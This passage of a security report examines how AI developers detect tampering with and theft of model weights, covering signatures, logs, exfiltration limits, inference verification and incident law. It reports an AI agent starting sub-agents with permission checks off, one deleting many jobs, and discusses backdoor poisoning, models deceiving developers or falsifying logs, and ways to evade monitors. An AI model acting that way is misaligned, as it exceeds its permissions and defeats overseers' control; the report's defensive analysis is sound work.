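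During training the weights change at every step, so there is no stable hash to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne consider storing the weights, gradients, optimizer state and data for each step, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. Signed checkpoints can protect the saved copies, but finding an alteration made between two checkpoints would require replaying the training between them.

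A signature also does not show that a model is the one the company meant to use. An older version, perhaps with a known weakness, still has a valid signature. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each model before customers can use it, and an independent check that the model in use matches an approved checkpoint. They also warn that an attacker could, without changing the weights, put the trigger for a hidden backdoor into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. A check of the weights would miss this.

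| What someone does | Result of checking the weights' signature at loading |
|---|---|
| Changes one weight after signing | Fails |
| Substitutes an unsigned model | Fails |
| Restores an older signed model | Passes, unless the server also checks which version the company approved |
| Changes the system prompt | Passes, unless the manifest includes the prompt |
| Poisons the data before training | Passes |
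| Copies the weights | Passes |

An administrator who controls the loading software can switch the check off or replace the expected hash. If he also controls the signing service, he can have a substitute model signed. An outsider who holds the original hash could expose him, but only by hashing the deployed weights on equipment the administrator does not control.

### What was already wrong when the developer signed

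A signature links a statement to whoever made it. The statement may be only that a model has a particular hash, and CoSAI says that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data that puts a backdoor in the model, the developer will sign the model with the backdoor in it. Servers that check the signature at loading will then accept the model, because it has not changed since it was signed.

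CoSAI suggests signing once at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. Even the earlier signature comes too late to reveal poisoned data, and searching the data beforehand may also fail to reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which even a language model that had exact details of the poisoning method failed to filter out the poisoned samples. They recommend testing the model's behavior and examining its internal workings at every checkpoint, but warn that attackers could design backdoors to evade such tests.

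### Access logs

An access log can record that someone read the weights, but usually not what that person did with them. Loading a model onto chips and copying it both begin with reading the whole file. The developer therefore has to compare the log with other records. For example, if ten servers restarted on Tuesday and the log shows eleven complete reads, someone should account for the extra one.

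A storage administrator could turn off the log before reading the file. He could also read a backup if the company logs access only to the original. Sending log entries to a second machine protects those already sent, but he could still stop the first machine from creating new ones.

An incident at Anthropic shows how such gaps can arise without a thief. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and their logging on the company's platforms for human feedback. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. No weights were involved. The company could still investigate because it had kept transcripts separately, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse in the ones its later review flagged. A dishonest administrator would look for a setting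 like this, which disables a safeguard and its logging together.

The other incident involved an AI agent. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, says that an employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and that nobody was logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. If the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing and probably nobody would have looked.

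### Approval by two people

In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic describes a system that requires two people to approve access to weights. An employee must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a colleague's agreement, and the permission expires automatically. Security staff then have less access to monitor, and a thief who steals one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights.

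The colleague is also a witness, since he may remember approving the request even if somebody later deletes it from the log. But he knows only the stated reason for the request, so he can't say whether the employee made a copy after getting access.

Two employees who cooperate can defeat the system. An administrator may not need an accomplice, because he could approve his own request from a second account or use an emergency bypass. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

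The company's security standard excluded the people best placed to do this, "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as those with standing access to systems that process weights, or the ability to request temporary access. According to rud.is, the August 2026 report still excluded them, along with nation-state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet protect its weights at that level.

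Some insiders may work for the cloud company that hosts the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that weights are at most as secure as that company. Anthropic requires its partners to use equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against insiders, but the host's administrators may still be able to alter records that the developer's staff cannot access.

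### Narrow exits

Weights are so large that a slow connection can delay their theft. If at most L bytes can leave each day, sending a model of M bytes takes at least M/L days. The Allen Institute's model takes up about 333 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 33 days to send it, giving the security team that long to notice unusual traffic.

Anthropic had introduced preliminary limits of this kind by May 2025. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had compromised much of its system would struggle to remove the weights before the company noticed. To set the limits, the company had already had to find out where its data was going. It thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

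A thief can steal weights faster by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that models can be compressed much further than usual if the thief is willing to repair them afterward, which considerably shortens estimates of how long a theft would take. A network limit based on the full size of the weights therefore allows too much traffic. Such a limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. And a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key, which is far too small to stand out in a traffic count.

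A network administrator could raise the limit for one destination or leave that destination out of the count. A counter run by the internet provider would still register the traffic, unless the administrator could alter that counter too.

### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that looks like a set of weights but that no training job or server needs, so any attempt to open it deserves an explanation. Real weights are harder to guard this way because legitimate programs read them all the time. Decoys can still cause false alarms, for instance when backup software reads every file on a disk. Anthropic's report mentions such traps only briefly.

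If a thief cannot tell the real file from nine decoys, he has a 10 percent chance of opening the real one first. He can improve his chances by finding out which file the company's servers load. Like Chubb's detector, a decoy is most likely to catch someone who has to guess. An insider who knows where the weights are can open them without touching a decoy, as Hobbs found the right height for each lever without over-lifting it.

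Anyone who manages the decoy files knows which ones to avoid, and anyone who manages the alerts can silence them. A company would do better to have a small separate team plant the decoys and receive the alerts on its own system, without telling the storage administrators which files are decoys.

### Checking a model's answers again

A server that answers customers' questions has to send out a lot of data, so the company can't simply block outgoing traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an intruder who fully controls such a server and tries to smuggle the weights out in its answers. Their defense checks whether the genuine model would have given those answers.

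A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then uses random numbers to choose one. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, question, settings and seed can repeat the choice. The check has four steps:

1. The machine that passes messages between customers and the model logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
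2. A separate verification server selects some of the logged answers at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each answer and estimates how likely honest software would have been to choose each token.
4. Security staff investigate if the answers differ too much from what the model should have produced.

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the verification server already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

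Rounding errors complicate the comparison, as they do when a verifier replays training. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. When they arranged the answers as a branching tree, about 95 percent of the points in it had only one continuation. With a Llama model on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8 percent. The verification server has to accept a few alternatives where rounding could have changed the choice. If it would accept Aₜ different tokens at position t, answers that pass the check can carry at most

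Σ log₂ Aₜ bits

of hidden information. A position with only one acceptable token adds nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0.

The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models, all open, with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information that could leak to below 0.5 percent. This is a calculated maximum, and they expect real thefts to achieve less, but they concede that a determined attacker might find prompts for which the server has to accept more alternatives.

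They apply the result to a model of 1 terabyte on a system that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Without the check, the whole model could leave in about one day. If only 0.5 percent of the traffic can carry stolen data, the time becomes

1,000 GB / (0.005 × 1,000 GB per day) = 200 days.

Compressing the weights first would shorten both times. The calculation also assumes that a larger model would behave like the 30-billion-weight one in the test.

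### How many honest answers the check would flag

The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or one in a hundred, but its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or one in ten thousand. No table of results shows which is correct, but the charts show the rate in percent, so the abstract probably omits a percent sign.

The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one false alarm 4.9 percent of the time at the lower rate (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰) and 99.3 percent of the time at the higher one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Even at the lower rate, a company would have far too many flagged answers to investigate them all. The rate also excludes a milder category, "suspicious", which could include up to 0.5 percent of tokens in the main results.

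Security staff would therefore have to look for patterns across many answers, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of pattern to each company. If 1 percent of messages contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one such message. To have the same chance of including at least 100, which would be easier to distinguish from innocent errors, the server has to check 12,460 messages.

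The same check can expose a swapped model, even if an intruder has disabled the hash check on the server that answers customers. Rinberg and colleagues report that a closely related method could almost always distinguish a model from a copy with weights rounded to four bits within 300 tokens. They did not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a smaller model drafts the text, but they explain how the check could accommodate it.

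### Ledgers for models and answers

The calculation holds only if the company logs every message exactly as the customer receives it. An intruder could evade the check by sending a message without logging it, or by logging the model's genuine answer while sending the customer something else. Hashing the log afterward would not reveal either. To prevent both, the logging machine would need to forward the same data it records, and data would need to have no other way out of the server.

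To protect the log, Rinberg and colleagues suggest two Merkle trees. A "model ledger" has an entry for each checkpoint, and an "inference ledger" has one for each recorded question and answer. A trusted logging device signs the hashes with a key that no other machine holds. Other systems keep any hashes they come across and periodically check that the ledgers still contain them. To remove an entry unnoticed, an intruder would have to compromise all these systems as well.

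The proposal also has the server that answers customers check everything it loads against the ledgers. This adds little protection against the intruder in the paper, who controls that server and can skip the check. The verification server's check of its own copy of the model matters more, because if an insider put the same altered weights on both servers, their answers would agree and comparing them would not reveal the change.

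Someone who administered the logging machine, the ledgers and the verification server could defeat the scheme by leaving messages out, finding out which answers the server would check, or suppressing the results. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using several verification servers in isolated environments, each run by a different team. But each server needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. The researchers would limit this risk by allowing little more than its verdicts to leave each server.

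### Marked copies

A developer can also put evidence into the weights before anyone steals them. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes that records which server a copy came from and when. An owner who finds a stolen copy can read the mark to learn where the theft took place. The mark survived a round of further training, but the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

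Marking a copy of the weights changes its hash, so the developer has to sign each server's copy separately. The mark is useless until the owner can examine the stolen weights, and a government that steals a model for its own use may never let anyone else see them. An administrator who runs the marking system could take the weights before they are marked, or give the stolen copy a mark that points to another server.

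## Inspection and response: who reads the evidence, and in time for what

An owner learns nothing from a watermark until somebody examines the stolen copy. Broken seals and log entries also help only if someone competent looks at them and acts. Chubb's lock forced the owner to notice tampering, because his key would not open it afterwards. Most other detectors depend on an inspector, who may be untrained, overworked or absent.

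### New Jersey's voting machines

New Jersey once relied on seals to protect its electronic voting machines. The vote-counting software was on replaceable chips, so anyone who could open the circuit-board cover could install a program that switched votes between candidates. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the machines as an expert witness in a lawsuit against the state.

Appel explains in CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* that poll workers were supposed to write the serial number of each machine's plastic seal on the official report, so that a substitute seal would stand out. His colleague Ed Felten obtained dozens of these reports, and about half had no number. Counties also tended to reuse serial numbers, so an attacker could buy a new seal with the right number. The seal also did not hold the circuit-board cover shut. The cover had a hole for its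 own seal, marked "DO NOT REMOVE", but the hole was empty. Appel thinks a repairman probably took the seal off to change the batteries and nobody replaced it.

New Jersey responded to Appel's findings by adding seals to its voting machines. Appel bought samples of the seals for about 50 cents each and practiced on them in his basement. He describes the results in CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* and in a later post on Freedom to Tinker. CITP Blog's *Seals on NJ voting machines, March 2009* (2011) covers the last set, which the state introduced in the middle of the trial.

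| Introduced | New seals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2008 | Tape, a wire seal and a screw cap | Appel defeated them all after about a day |
| January 2009 | Vinyl tape, a padlock seal and another screw cap | Appel defeated them all in a day or two |
| March 2009 | Softer tape, with superglue in the padlock seal and screw cap | Roger Johnston defeated them in court, with or without the glue |

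Johnston, whose team had defeated 244 seal designs, testified that the state now proposed six kinds of seal in nine places on each machine. He had never seen more than three, even in nuclear safeguards. He thought that so many seals made the machines less secure, because inspectors could not give any of them enough attention. The superglue also made inspection harder, because it dried differently each time and inspectors could not know what a normal seal looked like.

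Roger Johnston argues that a seal is only as good as the procedures for installing, recording and inspecting it. CITP Blog's *What an expert on seals has to say* reports that inspecting the seals on New Jersey's 10,000 voting machines would have cost over $100,000 per election, plus the cost of training. Johnston and Warner warn election officials not to assume that an intruder will either smash a seal or leave it alone, because even amateurs can defeat most seals and leave only subtle signs.

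Appel testified for the plaintiffs, and his demonstrations show only what an attacker could have done. But the half-empty reports are good evidence of how officials treated seals when no expert was watching. Appel called the state's procedures "not at all effective" in his academic paper on the case (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, 2011).

### The log that began the day before

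In 2010 a judge allowed New Jersey to keep the machines but ordered better procedures for the seals and tighter security on the laptops that programmed them. The laptop measures included turning on certain event logs. Appel had a chance to read one of these logs the next year, as he recounts in *NJ election cover-up* (2011).

Four people ran for two seats on a local party committee in Cumberland County. The official count gave one pair of candidates 34 and 33 votes and the other pair 9 and 10. More than 28 voters swore they had voted for the losing pair. The county's election administrator said she had swapped the candidates' positions by mistake while programming the voting machine, and that the technicians' test had missed the error.

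A court let Appel examine the laptop on 17 August 2011. Its event logs began on the afternoon of 16 August. A county computer analyst admitted he had deleted the earlier entries that day, along with some temporary files. He said the administrator had asked him to find out when the laptop's security settings had been tightened, and that he had deleted the temporary files because the machine was running slowly. The judge remarked that the analyst had also deleted the logs "for some reason". The judge thought the administrator's explanation the most likely one, but said he might never know exactly what had happened. He ordered a new election and recommended a criminal investigation.

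The log was useful only because its absence was suspicious. Cryptographic tags would have confirmed the deletion, which Appel had already noticed, but they could not have restored the entries, whereas an outside copy could have. The voters discovered the wrong result without help from a seal or a log, which was possible because the election was so small that 28 sworn statements contradicted the count.

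In *Why seals can't secure elections*, on the CITP Blog, Appel asks who should inspect the seals on a ballot box. Election officials have a conflict of interest, because the votes inside may remove the government they work for. In the 1890s, witnesses from every party watched the box all day, and a bell rang whenever someone put in a ballot. An AI developer that inspects its own training log for a regulator has a similar conflict. The regulator needs its own inspectors, trained well enough to recognize a bad record.

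### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Publishing the evidence lets more people inspect it, but each of them may assume that someone else is inspecting it. The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

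Fina entered the certificates in public Certificate Transparency logs, where Cloudflare could have found them. Cloudflare keeps some of these logs itself and sells its customers a warning service based on them. It still did not respond until 3 September 2025, 563 days after Fina issued the first certificate. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company lists three failures of its own:

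1. Its warning system did not cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
2. It had not filtered its alerts well enough, and there were too many for staff to review by hand.
3. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

Outsiders found the certificates first. Somebody posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security problems, but its staff misjudged both before finally noticing a message on a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) also described the certificates on a Mozilla mailing list that day. By the next evening, other readers had found more suspicious certificates from Fina, including one for an address assigned to Oracle.

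The problem went undetected for more than 18 months, but once Cloudflare's staff understood it, the response took less than 20 hours. They read the message at 10:59 on 3 September and told Fina and Microsoft at 12:16. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that night, and Fina had revoked the last of them by 6:33 the next morning.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and had destroyed the private keys, which Cloudflare could not verify. To misuse a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key and a way to intercept traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's systems trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's systems did not. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most software that uses such lookup services accepts unlogged certificates.

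### A model that won't load

The owner of a Chubb lock could not have overlooked the evidence for 563 days, unless he left his door shut for that long. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a model that nobody can load or release until its log passes a check. A developer could set this up by encrypting the weights and keeping the decryption key on a separate machine:

1. A server that needs the model sends the key machine the hash of the model's signed manifest.
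2. The key machine checks that the manifest is in the log, that the cosigners have signed the latest top hash, and that the log has only grown since the last check.
3. It also checks whether anyone has raised an alarm about this model that nobody has resolved.
4. If everything is in order, it sends the key. Otherwise the server cannot start the model.

Engineers who want their service running again have a strong reason to find out what went wrong. Popular models load many times a day, so the company would discover a problem quickly, but it might take months to discover one in an archived checkpoint.

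This arrangement should work well against intruders and careless staff. The key machine can check only what the log contains, so it would accept a false description of the training data and would not detect a thief who copied the decrypted weights from a server's memory. A dishonest developer could also keep an unencrypted copy and run that instead. A regulator would therefore want to require the check before something the developer cannot do alone, such as selling the model or renting a cloud company's chips.

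### The cost of stopping

If a failed check stops a training run, false alarms become expensive. For a run using 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a six-hour investigation would cost $120,000 in idle time. One estimate is that the chips in a very large run will silently corrupt numbers 100 to 1,000 times. If each error set off an alarm and stopped the run for six hours, the run would take 25 to 250 days longer.

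Often the developer can let the run continue while it investigates, as long as nobody uses or releases the checkpoints produced in the meantime. Let c be the cost of an hour of training, D the length of the investigation in hours, and r the chance that the alarm is real. Stopping costs cD every time. Continuing wastes cD only if the alarm turns out to be real, when the developer has to discard the work, so its expected cost is

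r × cD.

If one alarm in a hundred is real, continuing the training costs an average of $1,200 per alarm instead of $120,000. This calculation assumes that a tampered model can do no harm before the developer discards it. That is doubtful if the model can already act on the company's other systems, as some do during reinforcement learning. The assumption is wrong for a suspected theft, where the developer should cut the outgoing connection before investigating, because stopping the training would not stop the copying.

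### Who clears an alarm

The person who decides whether an alarm was false may want it to be false. Appel asks what election officials would do if someone cut every seal in sight. He suspects that most often they would not notice, and that the next most common reaction would be to notice and keep quiet, because "nobody wants to rock the boat". An engineer with a launch date to meet has the same temptation to keep quiet.

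A developer could follow the example of Chubb's separate regulating key and let only staff outside the training team clear alarms. It should also add an entry to the log for each decision, naming who cleared the alarm and giving the reason and the evidence. If one developer dismissed 400 alarms as chip errors while others with similar equipment each dismissed about 50 that way, a regulator would know to investigate that developer's dismissals.

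An adversary could also set off alarms on purpose. A reader of CITP Blog pointed out that somebody could make a voting machine look tampered with, without changing a vote, to cast doubt on the result. Similarly, a saboteur inside an AI company could damage one log entry every night to delay a training run. He gains much less if the company lets training continue during investigations. The company should still find out how he got access to the log, since someone who can damage an entry may be able to do worse.

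A patient thief might instead cause harmless alarms for weeks until the staff stopped taking them seriously. At Cloudflare, ordinary noise alone had this effect. Raising the alarm's threshold would reduce the number of harmless alarms but might also hide the theft. A company could keep the threshold and thoroughly investigate a random sample of the minor alarms, so that the thief could not count on any particular one being ignored.

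### When detection deters

An intruder may give up the idea if he expects to be caught. Let G be what he gains if he succeeds, L what he loses if caught, and q the chance of detection. If being caught also costs him the gain, his expected profit is

(1 − q)G − qL,

which is negative when

q > G / (G + L).

Suppose a buyer offers an employee $10 million for a model's weights, and the employee considers prison and the end of his career as bad as losing $30 million. If he gets the money only when he isn't caught, the theft stops being worthwhile to him once the chance of being caught reaches 10/(10 + 30), or 25 percent.

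The detector's success rate is only one part of q. Suppose the theft leaves a trace 90 percent of the time, someone reads the relevant record half the time, and investigators who read it identify the right person half the time. The employee's chance of being caught is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5 percent, and the theft is worth the risk. If someone read every record, the chance would rise to 45 percent and the theft would no longer be worth the risk, with no change to the detector. The higher chance deters the employee only if he knows that the company reads its logs.

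A foreign state has much less to lose. If it values the weights at $1 billion and expects detection to cost it $10 million in diplomatic trouble, the threshold is about 99 percent. Even this is too optimistic, because a state that is caught after copying the weights keeps them. Its expected profit is then G − qL, so an attempt stops paying only when

q > G / L.

Here G/L is 100, and no probability can exceed 1, so the state would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught. The same correction raises the employee's threshold from 25 to 33 percent if he keeps his money.

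These figures are guesses, and real intruders may misjudge their chances or act on orders. It is also unclear what to enter as L for an AI model that tampers with its log. The developer can retrain the model or shut it down, but nobody knows whether that would deter a model the way prison deters a person.

### Detection in time

A state that detection cannot deter may still fail if the owner stops it before it finishes. If Tₐ is the delay before someone notices the interference, Tᵣ the time the response takes, and Tₕ the time from the start of the interference to irreversible harm, the owner needs

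Tₐ + Tᵣ < Tₕ.

The last revocation of the Fina certificates came 564 days after the first certificate was issued. An attacker with the private keys and control of a victim's connection could have used a certificate almost immediately. Fina happened to revoke several within minutes, but one stayed valid for 102 days.

With an altered training run, the developer usually has longer. The harm becomes irreversible when the developer publishes the weights or the model does something that nobody can undo. Until then, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the alteration. If somebody tampers with the run above on day 20 and the developer discovers it on day 50, going back loses 30 days of training, worth $14.4 million. If the developer kept only the last week's checkpoints, they all contain the alteration, and it has to start again, losing $24 million. The developer therefore has to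 keep checkpoints for longer than it takes to detect tampering. Daily checkpoints from a 90-day run would fill about 180 terabytes if each were the size of the Allen Institute's.

In a weight theft, Tₕ ends when the thief has a complete copy. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying the Allen Institute's model takes about 33 days. If security staff review the traffic every week and need a day to respond, the thief gets at most 80 gigabytes, or about a quarter of the model. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, the thief would have the whole model in under five minutes. No human review is that fast, so the system would have to block the transfer automatically. Checking a model's answers for smuggled data might stretch a theft to 200 days, but the delay helps only if someone follows up the suspicious answers within that time.

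Microsoft could block Fina's certificates on its customers' computers in a few hours, but nobody can block stolen weights on a thief's own machines. Late detection may still help the owner find the thief, close the security gap that allowed the theft and warn people about what the model can do.

### What the law requires

By late 2026, both the European Union and California had rules on incidents and the security of model weights. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Recital 115* lists accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft among the threats to consider. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs while in use. It does not cover training runs or require the logs to be tamper-evident.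 ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that 2026 amendments delay some of the Act's requirements.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the code's detailed provisions on weights and incidents. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

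| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of unreleased weights | A register of every device that stores them, encryption, and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they prevent unauthorized changes and transfers |
| Is a theft of weights reportable? | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
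| Deadline for the first report | Five days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| How long to keep records | Five years for incidents, ten for documents describing the model | Five years for information removed from published documents |
| Tamper-evident log | Not required | Not required |

The code comes closest to requiring tamper evidence in its requirement that developers check training data for signs of tampering. It also requires a security team to monitor alerts, and its definition of insider threats includes senior managers and AI models. Developers can substitute other security measures that achieve the same objectives. The code requires no security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

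Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is not itself a "critical safety incident" if nobody is hurt. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer may have to report it even without an injury, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that falsified its own log could therefore meet the definition, while an employee who falsified the log to hide a theft would not.

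In both places, the deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that never reads its logs may never have to report anything. The code's requirement to monitor alerts reduces this problem. Even so, five days is much longer than an unrestricted theft takes, so the report is better suited to helping a regulator investigate than to stopping the thief.

The code also states that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of it, and tells developers to keep records in advance. But they can wait until the regulator asks to compile some of the evidence that they followed the code, including records of their key decisions. A dishonest developer could use that time to make the evidence look better. Handing over hashes of the records as it created them would prevent this.

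The code already provides a natural point for such a check, because developers must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The office could ask for the log's signed top hash and the relevant proofs with the report, although this would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Someone at the office would then have to examine them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, and since that date the Commission has had the power to demand information and access to models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit at 36. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit, though the two figures may not cover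 the same staff. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).
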